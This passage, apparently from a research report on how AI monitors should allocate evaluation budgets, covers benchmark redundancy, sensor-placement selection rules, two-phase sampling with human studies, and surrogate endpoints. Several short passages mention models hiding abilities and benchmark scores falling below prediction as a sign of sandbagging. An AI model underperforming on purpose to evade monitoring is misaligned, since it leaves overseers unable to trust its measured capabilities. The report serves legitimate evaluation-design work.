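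The scenario list for a water network is nearly complete, since a contaminant has to enter somewhere at some time. Even so, Ostfeld and colleagues found no evidence that a design that does well against the standard attack will also do well against the others. Later work found that the designs were similar for three of the four types of attack but differed for an attack at two junctions. A list of AI dangers would have to come from past incidents and experts' imagination. The method assigns no value to detecting a danger that isn't on the list, so it would undervalue expert surveys and incident counts, which can pick up dangers nobody thought of.

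Shortening a list of attacks by random sampling is also risky. Most attacks in the large network affected few junctions, but a small number spread widely, and Krause and colleagues warn that a small sample would probably miss them.

The contest treated all attacks as equally likely, and Ostfeld and colleagues name unequal threats as a subject for further research. For AI, people disagree enormously about the probabilities, but only part of that disagreement affects which set of sensors to choose. If one expert thinks every danger is 50 times as likely as another expert does, both will choose the same set for a fixed budget, because multiplying all the gains by 50 doesn't change which set has the highest score. They will choose differently only if they disagree about how likely or harmful the dangers are relative to one another. Disagreement about the overall level of danger affects how large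 the budget should be.

Detection probabilities are harder to obtain, because few models are known to be dangerous. A laboratory can deliberately train test models to hide an ability, then count how many an indicator detects. If it detects eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 44% to 97%. In the safeguard example, the indicator's value would then be anywhere between 1.7 and 6.0. The test models may also be easier to detect than a model that learned to hide its abilities without anyone intending it.

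The loss in each scenario depends on how people respond to an alarm as well as on the danger itself. A water utility can close valves, and the contest fixed the response delay at zero or three hours. After an AI alarm, a developer might pause within days, negotiate for months or release the model anyway. A portfolio's scores are therefore only as accurate as the assumptions about that response. The water method also assumes that installing a sensor doesn't change where the water flows, but developers may train their models to do well on whatever a monitor measures.

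A monitor could still use the method with expert estimates in place of a simulator. Ten dangers and 20 indicators would require 200 sensitivities, ten probabilities and ten losses. Each expert could estimate these in less than four hours at one minute per estimate, which is how long superforecasters spent on quick ratings in the conditional-trees study. The monitor could repeat the selection with each expert's numbers and start by funding the indicators that appear in nearly every result.

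Estimating which indicators fail together would take much longer. Twenty indicators form 190 pairs, so ten dangers would require 1,900 more estimates and about 32 hours from each expert. Omitting these estimates would mean assuming that the indicators' errors are independent, which overvalues indicators that duplicate each other. Existing benchmark scores can partly replace the estimates, because many models have been tested on the same benchmarks and their scores show directly which benchmarks tend to agree.

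## Sensor-placement methods applied to AI benchmarks

Anyone can check how much benchmarks overlap by putting public scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If two benchmarks rank the models in almost the same order, one can largely replace the other. Several groups have built such tables since 2025, and they agree that benchmarks overlap heavily but disagree about which ones are worth keeping.

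### Five benchmarks in place of 133

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Developers report only some benchmarks for each model, so 77% of the possible scores are missing. Their method, BenchPress, predicts each missing score as the sum of four terms: the overall average, the model's usual distance from it, the benchmark's usual distance from it, and a correction for how this model does on this kind of benchmark. The correction uses two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 percentage points.

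The analysis uses two factors because that number recovered hidden scores best. The stronger factor tracks general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The weaker one separates coding and long-document tests from competition mathematics and web research.

Their other evidence, that two factors explain over 90% of the variation between models, is weaker than it sounds. It comes from small, gap-free blocks of the table, ranging from 4 benchmarks and 42 models to 13 benchmarks and 6 models. Five factors can reproduce any six-model block exactly, so two would explain at least 40% of its variation even if the scores were random.

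Other methods find more factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgement. One criterion was that the factors explain 85% of the variation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only as many factors as improved predictions from a mostly empty table, which excludes any too weak to estimate. Two is therefore the most factors that table can support, and models may well have more than two separate abilities.

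The most useful result for a buyer is a set of five benchmarks that predicts the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points: GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Five cheaper benchmarks give an error of 4.55 points. For comparison, Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same benchmark with different software can shift a score by more than five points.

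Two features of the test make the 3.93 error figure look better than it should. The researchers used the same table to pick the five benchmarks and to measure the error, and they counted the five known scores as perfect predictions. Those known scores could make up as much as 16% of the total.

A stricter test used only models released earlier, plus a few randomly chosen scores from the new model, to predict the scores of each of 27 models. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Known scores again counted as predictions with zero error, so for a model with 30 scores in the table, a third of the errors would be zero when ten scores were known.

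### Counting the dimensions of a leaderboard

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure overlap with a single number, the effective dimensionality of a set of scores. A standard technique called principal component analysis splits the variation between models into independent components. If these account for shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the variation, then

effective dimensionality = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

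Six components with equal shares give 6, one component with a 100% share gives 1, and two components with shares of 75% and 25% give 1.6.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which reported six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 models, has an effective dimensionality of 1.66. MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, changes it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark. Sha and Zhao therefore call IFEval the only irreplaceable benchmark in the set.

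Removing MMLU-Pro, which appears redundant, moves the top-ranked model down to fourth place and shifts 1,477 models by more than 100 places. The set of four benchmarks that best reproduces the full ranking includes both MMLU-Pro and BBH. The full ranking counts their shared ability twice, so a shorter list has to do the same to reproduce it. A buyer can therefore drop a duplicate benchmark when the goal is to measure separate abilities, but not necessarily when the goal is to reproduce an average.

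*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) found a similar effect in 12 benchmarks of the spatial and visual reasoning that robots need. Two pairs of benchmarks had correlations above 0.85, and merging each pair into one score moved 22 of 51 models by three or more places in the overall ranking. About half of the agreement between benchmarks disappeared once the researchers controlled for general capability, estimated from nine benchmarks unrelated to robots.

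The study then selected benchmarks greedily, one at a time. It ranked each candidate by multiplying the spread of the models' scores by the share of the benchmark's variation that those already chosen don't explain. Four benchmarks reached 78.5% of the total for all twelve. But the measure of spread, the Gini coefficient, divides by the average score and so favours hard tests. Counting wrong answers instead of right ones would have changed the first pick.

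### Four rules for choosing what to run

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compares rules for choosing benchmarks, including two from the sensor-placement literature. The rules are evaluated by how well scores on the chosen benchmarks predict scores on the rest, for models that were not used to make the choice.

The prediction model is a linear regression that needs only the correlations between benchmarks. It first converts every score into standard deviations above or below the benchmark's average. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 and a new AI model scores two standard deviations above average on one, the regression predicts a score 1.8 standard deviations above average on the other. With several chosen benchmarks, it weights each one to account for their overlap. R-squared measures how accurate the predictions are, where 1 means perfect and 0 means no better than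 always guessing the average.

Smola's four objectives are different ways of scoring a set of benchmarks:

- *Explained variance* adds up, over all benchmarks, the share of each one's variation that the chosen set explains.
- *Facility location* credits each benchmark only with its best single stand-in from the chosen set. The name comes from the problem of siting warehouses so that every customer is close to one.
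- *Entropy* favours sets whose scores are hard to guess from one another, so it adds whichever benchmark the current set predicts worst.
- *Mutual information* measures how much the chosen scores reveal about the rest. It adds a benchmark that the current set predicts poorly but the remaining ones predict well.

Explained variance and facility location are coverage objectives, because they score a benchmark by what it predicts. Facility location has diminishing returns, so greedy selection is still guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. Explained variance does not always have diminishing returns, because two benchmarks together can sometimes predict more than the sum of what each predicts alone.

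To see how the rules differ, suppose a monitor can choose among eight tests. Four measure knowledge and have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Three measure coding and have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. Each knowledge test has a correlation of 0.3 with each coding test. The eighth test measures something new and is uncorrelated with the other seven.

| Rule | First pick | Second pick | Third pick |
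|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance or facility location | Knowledge | Coding | New |
| Entropy | Knowledge | New | Coding |
| Mutual information | Knowledge | Coding | Another knowledge test |

If each benchmark's credit is its squared correlation with its best stand-in, a knowledge test has a coverage score of 3.70, made up of 1 for itself, 0.81 for each of the other three knowledge tests and 0.09 for each coding test. Once that test is selected, a coding test adds 1.71, the new test adds 1 and a second knowledge test adds 0.19. Entropy selection starts with a tie, which Smola breaks using explained variance. It then picks the new test because no other benchmark predicts it. Mutual information gives the new test no value because that test provides no information about the others.

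### Results on eleven score tables

Smola assembled eleven tables of public scores and split the models in each one 50 times, each time choosing benchmarks using nine tenths of the models and predicting scores for the remaining tenth. The table shows the average R-squared for the four main score tables when five benchmarks were chosen.

| Scores | Facility location | Explained variance | Entropy | Mutual information | Random choice |
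|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test, 5,452 models | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| 56 text-embedding tasks, 263 models | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, 118 models | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.503 | 0.465 | 0.563 |
| 49 benchmarks from an earlier BenchPress table, 83 models | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.300 | −0.059 | 0.120 |

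Across all eleven tables, Smola compared the rules in 32 settings, with three, five or ten benchmarks. Facility location was significantly better than entropy in 15 settings, mutual information in 15 and random choice in 16, and it was never significantly worse than any of them. Explained variance beat it in six settings, but by no more than 0.005. Some of the tables share data, and Smola did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the overall pattern deserves more weight than any single result.

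The information rules do worse because they measure proportional reductions in uncertainty, so halving a tiny uncertainty counts as much as halving a large one, although only the large one matters much for prediction error. On the nine pooled leaderboards, mutual information usually picked the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto first. By Smola's estimate, the other benchmarks jointly explain 95% of its variation, but on its own it predicts them with an R-squared of only 0.170. MMLU's astronomy subject, which the explained-variance rule usually picked first, reaches 0.533. An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information, but that conclusion depended on how rounding errors happened to break a tie.

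Choosing subjects carefully makes little difference on MMLU, where five subjects picked at random already reach 0.890. Careful selection matters more when the budget covers only one or two benchmarks, or when benchmarks differ in price.

Smola's test shows how much subject length can matter when choosing subjects under a fixed budget. With a budget of 1% of MMLU's 14,042 questions, facility location reached an R-squared of 0.836 when it took each subject's length into account. When it ignored length and skipped any subject that didn't fit the budget, it reached 0.373, compared with 0.707 for random choice.

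This is because 1% is 140 questions and the shortest subjects have 100, so the budget covers only one subject. Of the first five subjects the cost-blind rule picks, only college mathematics and abstract algebra are short enough to fit. The rule added those two because its other picks predicted them badly, and neither is the best predictor of any other subject. A list that works well for a large budget can therefore work badly for a small one, even if the buyer follows its order.

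Facility location also did well on later models. For three of the tables, Smola chose five benchmarks using older models and then predicted scores for newer models. Facility location had the highest R-squared on two tables and was close to the best on the third, while mutual information fell behind on all three. Each result comes from a single cut-off date between older and newer models.

On the earlier BenchPress table, no rule did significantly better than random choice, whatever the number of benchmarks, because too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations reliably. The estimated correlations implied an R-squared of 0.756, but the actual figure on new models was −0.085, slightly worse than guessing the average. On MMLU, the expected and actual figures were 0.921 and 0.920. When Smola used only a tenth of the models in the nine pooled leaderboards, about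 a dozen, no rule did better than random choice there either.

This casts some doubt on the five benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend. Their chosen sets beat random ones at every budget, but they measured this on the same table they used to choose the sets. The two results don't contradict each other, because their later table is larger, their prediction method is different, and median error is less sensitive than R-squared to occasional large misses. A buyer should still set some models aside and check that the chosen benchmarks beat random ones on those models. Tests of dangerous abilities will often fail this check, because few models have been run on them.

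### Coverage, novelty and early warning

The new test in the example is irreplaceable by BenchScope's measure. Removing it lowers the set's effective dimensionality from 2.8 to 2.2, a larger drop than removing any other benchmark causes. A coverage rule omits the new test when the budget allows only two benchmarks, because a coding test predicts more of the other scores. The rule selects the new test as well when the budget allows three, so the two approaches conflict only when the budget is small.

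A monitor looking for early warning needs to avoid missing a serious danger, which is a different aim from predicting every score or measuring as many abilities as possible. A few benchmarks chosen for coverage measure general capability well, so they can warn of dangers that grow with it, but they give little warning of a danger that depends on an ability they don't track.

Smola's results support this concern. When the selection excluded a whole group of benchmarks, the chosen benchmarks predicted that group no better than random ones did. In the table Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled, a safety test is among the five benchmarks least closely related to general capability.

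Choosing tests for novelty alone would be a mistake, though, because a noisy test also looks novel. Adding a seventh column of random numbers to the six leaderboard scores would raise their effective dimensionality from 1.66 to about 2.16 if all seven columns had the same spread, which is a bigger change than removing IFEval makes. Navasardyan and Davtyan warn that a benchmark may be hard to predict either because it measures something distinct or because it is noisy, and that telling these apart requires repeated runs. A novel test may also be reliable but irrelevant. For example, a model's skill at following formatting instructions may be only weakly related to whether it is dangerous.

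A better rule for early warning is to keep the coverage objective but weight each benchmark by how much harm the monitor could prevent by knowing its score. Suppose the new test in the example tracks a serious danger. It becomes the second pick if its weight is more than 1.71 times that of the others, and the first pick if its weight is more than 3.70 times that of the others. The weighted facility-location objective still has diminishing returns, so the greedy algorithm's guarantee still holds.

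The weights produce a sensible portfolio of a few general tests, followed by reliable tests of specific dangers that the general ones predict badly. Monitors who can't agree on weights could get much the same result by using Smola's suggestion to start with some mandatory benchmarks and choose the rest greedily around them.

### When a predictable score is still worth measuring

Zeng and Papailiopoulos explicitly reject dropping a benchmark just because a monitor can predict its scores. They say that their method identifies scores that people can currently infer, and that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails, whether it was trained on the test questions, and how it performs on new kinds of data.

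Even a small typical error can matter near an alarm threshold. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a median error of 3.93 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.8. A model predicted to score five points below the threshold then has about a 20% chance of being above it. Large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, so models predicted to score further below the threshold are more likely to be above it than this calculation suggests.

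The errors are also likely to be largest for the models that matter most. Across the 84 models, the largest prediction error was about 40 times the smallest. Predictions were better when the table contained recent models and models with similar strengths. The method is unreliable for models with no close match in the table, which could easily include a model with an unexpected dangerous ability.

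BenchScope reports that effective dimensionality on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 1.40 among fairly strong models and rose again to 2.52 among the strongest, perhaps because their developers trained them in different ways. The overlap between tests seen in ordinary models may therefore overstate how well a few tests describe the leading ones.

Correlations between benchmark scores can change sign from one group of models to another. Across all 4,576 models, mathematics scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with scores on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. In a selection of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao caution that two tests can agree because they measure the same ability, or because current models happen to gain two different abilities together. In the second case, if a developer trained a model for only one of the abilities, its score on one test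 would no longer predict its score on the other, and a monitor that had dropped one of the tests might not notice.

A table of scores also can't separate shared errors from a shared ability. Two accurate tests of the same ability will agree closely, and so will two tests whose questions have leaked into the training data.

A predictable benchmark can also serve as a check on the others. A model that scores far above its prediction may have trained on the test questions, and one that scores far below may be hiding an ability. Predictability makes a benchmark more useful here because smaller discrepancies are noticeable when the prediction is more accurate. But the monitor has to run the benchmark to make the comparison.

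Predictions are most useful for deciding which runs to skip. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate each prediction's reliability from how much several methods disagree and how many related scores are available. Among the 20% of predictions they rate most reliable, the median error is 1.83 points. A monitor could skip a run if its prediction is in that group and far from any threshold that would change a decision. It could then spend the money on models whose scores are in doubt.

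If every monitor used the same five benchmarks, developers would have a reason to train for those five, and the correlations used for prediction would weaken. The data needed to detect the change would also become scarce. Smola recommends running the full set periodically to guard against this. The evidence covers only benchmarks and leaderboard scores, and Smola did not include the cost of evaluations by people. Replacing a randomised trial with a cheap test therefore requires separate evidence that the test's scores track what people can do with a model's help.

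## Costly human studies and cheap proxies

A biosecurity official wants to know how much more a novice can do in a laboratory with a model's help, and only a human study measures that directly. A large study can cost more than a thousand benchmark runs, so few monitors can afford one for every model. Most rely on a proxy, a cheaper substitute such as a benchmark of how well the model answers questions about laboratory work.

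A monitor can use both methods by running the proxy on many cases, running the human study on a small random sample of those cases, and using the human results to correct the proxy results.

### Two-phase sampling

Statisticians call this design two-phase or double sampling. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) credits it to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced it in 1938. Epidemiologists use it when they have basic records for a whole population but can afford a laboratory test for only some patients.

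Suppose a monitor wants to know how well people do on average, with a model's help, over a large collection of tasks. It runs the proxy on N tasks and the human study on n of them, chosen at random. Its estimate is

estimate = human average on the n tasks + b × (proxy average on all N tasks − proxy average on the n tasks)

where b is the slope of the line that best predicts human results from proxy scores. If the n tasks happen to be easier than usual, their proxy scores will be above average, and the correction lowers the estimate.

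Let σ² be the variance of the human results between tasks, and r their correlation with the proxy. The proxy predicts a share r² of the variance, and the estimate averages that share over all N tasks. Only the human study picks up the remaining 1 − r², so the estimate averages it over just n tasks:

Var(estimate) = σ² × [r²/N + (1 − r²)/n]

Even if the proxy is free and N is unlimited, the variance is at least 1 − r² times the variance from the n human studies alone.

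Now let a proxy run cost 1 and a human study cost k. For a fixed total cost N + kn, the variance is smallest when

N/n = √k × r/√(1 − r²)

At that mix, the variance as a share of what the same money would achieve on human studies alone is

[√(1 − r²) + r/√k]²

The proxy is worth running only if this share is below 1, which requires k to be above [r/(1 − √(1 − r²))]².

| Correlation r | Variance left if the proxy is free | Proxy pays if a human study costs more than | Best number of proxy runs per human study, if k = 1,000 | Variance left at that mix |
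|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 42 times as much | 10 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 14 times as much | 18 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 4 times as much | 42 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 1.9 times as much | 96 | 12% |

If proxy and human results have a correlation of 0.8 and a human study costs 1,000 times as much as a proxy run, the best mix is about one human study for every 42 proxy runs. The proxy runs use only 4% of the budget, and the rest goes to human studies.

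Suppose a trial of one task costs $10,000, an automated run costs $10, and the budget is $100,000. The monitor could pay for ten trials, or for nine trials and 1,000 automated runs. At r = 0.8, the second plan is as precise as about 25 trials. Estimating the slope from only nine pairs of results reduces that to about 21 if the results are normally distributed. Five trials and 5,000 automated runs would be only as precise as about nine trials, which is worse than spending the whole budget on ten trials.

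The correlation is also hard to estimate from so few pairs. If nine pairs have a sample correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.96, which covers nearly every row of the table.

### Weak and strong raters

Prediction-powered inference is a modern form of the same idea, in which the proxy is a machine-learning system's prediction of the costly result. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein et al., 2025) shows how to divide a budget between a cheap "weak rater", such as a small AI model that grades answers, and an expensive "strong rater", such as a human expert.

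Their method starts with the weak rating G of every case. With probability p it also buys the strong rating H, and then adds (H − G)/p to the weak rating. Dividing by p makes each correction stand in for the cases that received none. The average is therefore right in expectation however poor the weak rater is, and a poor weak rater costs only precision. The best fixed probability is

p = √[(1/k) × M/(Var(H) − M)]

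where M is the average squared difference between the two ratings. If the weak ratings have been rescaled to predict the strong ones as well as a straight line can, M equals (1 − r²)Var(H), and the formula gives one strong rating per 42 weak ones in the example above. Without rescaling, M can be larger than Var(H) even when the correlation is high. In that case the method buys the strong rating every time.

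Further savings are possible when the weak rater is less accurate on some cases than on others. The best policy is then to request a strong rating with probability proportional to the weak rater's expected error on each case, and to always request one when that error is very large.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this by estimating how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. They needed about 40% of the budget that strong ratings alone would have required to reach a typical error of five percentage points. They had tuned the policy on comparisons between other models, and the gains were smaller when they tuned it on the first 200 cases instead. Both raters were AI systems, with the majority verdict of ten runs of a larger model standing in for the expert, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how much the method would save on human judgement. On a question-answering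 task with human labels, the improvements were consistent but modest.

They also note that others have found little benefit when the automatic rater is inaccurate. One paper they cite, by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, is subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data". In the two-phase formula, even a free proxy needs a correlation above 0.71 to do better than doubling the number of human results.

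These methods suit measurements made up of many small cases, such as software repairs. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) checks the automatic grader of SWE-bench Verified against human judgment. Four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

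The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for this, METR found that the automatic grader's pass rate was 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers', with a standard error of 2.7. With that gap, a score of 60% would mean that a model could fix roughly 36% of issues to a maintainer's satisfaction. The models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so the gap is not a fixed limit on what they can do.

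### Novices in a laboratory

A randomised trial of people doing laboratory work costs far more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. At the hypothetical $50 an hour used earlier for volunteers, the participants' time would have cost about $1.1 million.

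AI models of that period already outscored experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. In the laboratory, four people with AI help completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI help and 55.3% without it, but even that could have been chance (p = 0.059). After seeing the results, the researchers added a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

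Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five participants with AI access never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

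The trial was too small to answer its main question. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, it would have needed about 630 participants for an 80% chance. The designers had expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.15, and the panel had predicted a factor of 2.25. Both lie inside the interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial did not rule out either effect.

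The result's effect on a decision depends on how large an increase someone would act on. If the interval is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 1% chance that AI help at least triples a novice's success rate, a 14% chance that it at least doubles it, and a 40% chance that it raises it by at least half. An official who would restrict a model only if it tripled the success rate could have decided against a restriction, but one who would act on an increase of half would have been left almost undecided.

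The result also came too late to inform decisions about the models tested. Most were available before the trial began, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session on 22 August 2025. The result could still affect how much weight the next decision gives to benchmark scores, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case for newer models or for people with better tools.

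### Developers with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, got a clearer answer for much less money. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI tools. The developers earned $150 an hour for roughly 490 hours, or about $74,000 in total. Randomising tasks instead of people yielded more information from this small group, because each developer worked under both conditions.

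Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, while economists had forecast a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. The best models at the time could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

This result could have changed a decision, because its interval excludes all of those forecasts and the paper came out in July 2025, about a month after the study period ended. A monitor who was ready to warn that AI was speeding up AI research, based on benchmark scores or developers' impressions, had good reason to wait. However, the result applies to experienced people working on large, familiar projects, and Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI was useless elsewhere or that the result would hold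 for later models.

METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the original trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The study therefore missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the true saving is probably larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speed-ups of 5%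 to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers, under assumptions deliberately chosen to give high estimates.

A monitor who would act on a 20% time saving could have learned very little from these results. The interval for returning developers includes 20%, while the interval for new recruits excludes it, but only if nothing is missing from the data. The study had three times as many tasks but produced a less useful answer. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which saved money but, METR thinks, probably made the missing-data problem worse and so weakened the evidence.

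*Optimal linear estimation in two-phase sampling* notes that survey statisticians increasingly use the two-phase design to deal with people who don't respond. To use this design, METR would randomly choose a few of the developers who refused, pay them enough to change their minds, and let them represent the others who refused. METR is considering something close to this, with shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay rates.

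METR (2026) has also used a cheaper measurement, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much more value they produce with AI. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports the answer as 1.4 to 2 times. A monitor would want to correct such answers, since the developers in the original trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. But the only available correction comes from sixteen people using early-2025 tools, who reported on speed rather than value.

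### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have long experience with proxies that fail. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a trial uses in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. Surrogate endpoints make trials shorter and cheaper because blood pressure changes within weeks, while deaths may take years to accumulate.

The best-known failure of a surrogate measure involves irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular beats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested whether the drugs saved lives, patients taking encainide or flecainide died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo. Irregular beats did predict death, but the drugs also harmed the heart in ways that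 did not show up in the count of irregular beats.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for a surrogate. Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. A high correlation between surrogate and outcome is not enough to pass, because it describes patients under past conditions and the treatment is new.

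In AI monitoring, the changes a developer makes between one model and the next are the equivalent of a new treatment. Suppose that, among past models, a score ten points higher on a biology benchmark went with a success rate three points higher among novices, at a correlation of 0.9. A developer then trains its next model on questions like the benchmark's, and its score rises by 20 points. Based on the old relationship, novice success should rise by six points, but the true change may be zero. Running the benchmark more often would make the prediction more precise but would not correct this error.

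A better score on a proxy can even accompany a worse outcome. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research by Bansal and others in which maximizing an AI system's standalone accuracy could make it less useful to the person working with it, because people struggle to predict when a complex system will be wrong.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) illustrates a different trap. It uses an AI judge to read 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff did with a coding agent, and to estimate how long each job would have taken without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time the staff actually spent gives a time savings factor of 1.5 to 13. On a logarithmic scale, the judge's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with 34 human estimates. By the two-phase formula, a free proxy with that correlation would remove 69%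 of the variance.

But the 34 human estimates also measure time saved, and the monitor wants to know about productivity. People use AI for jobs they would otherwise skip, and in the sample from one staff member such jobs made up 47% of the estimated time. METR therefore treats the savings as a soft upper limit on the real gain. A small set of human estimates can correct a large set of proxy estimates only if the human estimates measure the right quantity. The research group Epoch AI has applied a version of the method to code submissions for OpenAI's Codex tool, and says it has nothing to check its estimates of working hours against.

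The laboratory trial also has a possible surrogate, which is how far participants progress through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Progress is much easier to measure than completion of the tasks, which only nine people achieved. If novices mostly fail because they run out of time, those who get further should eventually finish more often, and progress is a good surrogate. But if they fail because the last steps need a manual skill that can't be learned from a model's text, progress will exaggerate the danger. The trial was too small to show which explanation is right.

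Two-phase sampling protects against a bad proxy only if the human studies are a random sample of the cases the monitor wants to know about, so that the correction includes whatever the proxy misses. That condition fails when the human studies cover last year's models and the proxy covers this year's. In the $100,000 example, if the gap between proxy and human result moved by half a standard deviation from one year to the next, the expected squared error would rise at least sixfold, and no number of automated runs would reduce it.

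The software reviews show some signs of such movement. The gap between the automatic grader and the maintainers widened by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best at the time, the figure fell to 4.1 points a year and was not statistically significant. GPT-5's patches also had more code quality problems than those from Anthropic's models, so a correction estimated on one company's models may not fit another's. For laboratory work, nobody can yet check whether benchmark scores and novices' success rise together from one generation of models to the next, because that would take several trials like the one in 2025.

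### Letting the proxy trigger the study

The designs described so far fix in advance how many cases get a human study. Under a staged rule, the evaluator runs the proxy first and pays for the human study only if the result gives cause for concern. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers: automatic benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users for quick design work, and studies with real participants for systems that are close to release or in a new field. They don't recommend replacing real participants with simulated users, because simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real people. Like Schwartz and Waters (2026) in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, they also want evaluators to share the infrastructure for human studies, which would lower the cost of each study.

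The safeguard example shows the value of staging. The safeguard indicator is the proxy and is assumed to be free. The human study is assumed to cost 2, with a sensitivity of 95%, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and errors that are independent of the proxy's. The last row of the table instead uses the more easily triggered indicator from earlier, which has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 30%.

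| Plan | Models that get a human study | Value before costs | Cost of human studies | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard indicator only | None | 4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |
| Human study of every model | 100% | 6.70 | 2.00 | 4.70 |
| Human study of a random 17% | 17% | 4.96 | 0.34 | 4.62 |
| Human study after a safeguard alarm | 17% | 5.99 | 0.34 | 5.65 |
| Human study after an alarm from the more easily triggered indicator | 37% | 6.95 | 0.73 | 6.22 |

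Studying the models that set off the safeguard alarm costs the same as studying a random 17% of models, but it adds nearly four times as much value. After an alarm, the chance of danger is 47% and the monitor is about to impose a costly precaution, so a study that might show the precaution is unnecessary is worth 8.2. Without an alarm, the same study is worth 0.86, which is less than it costs. A funder who ranks human studies and benchmarks by average value per dollar would miss this difference, and that ranking can also leave large studies underfunded.

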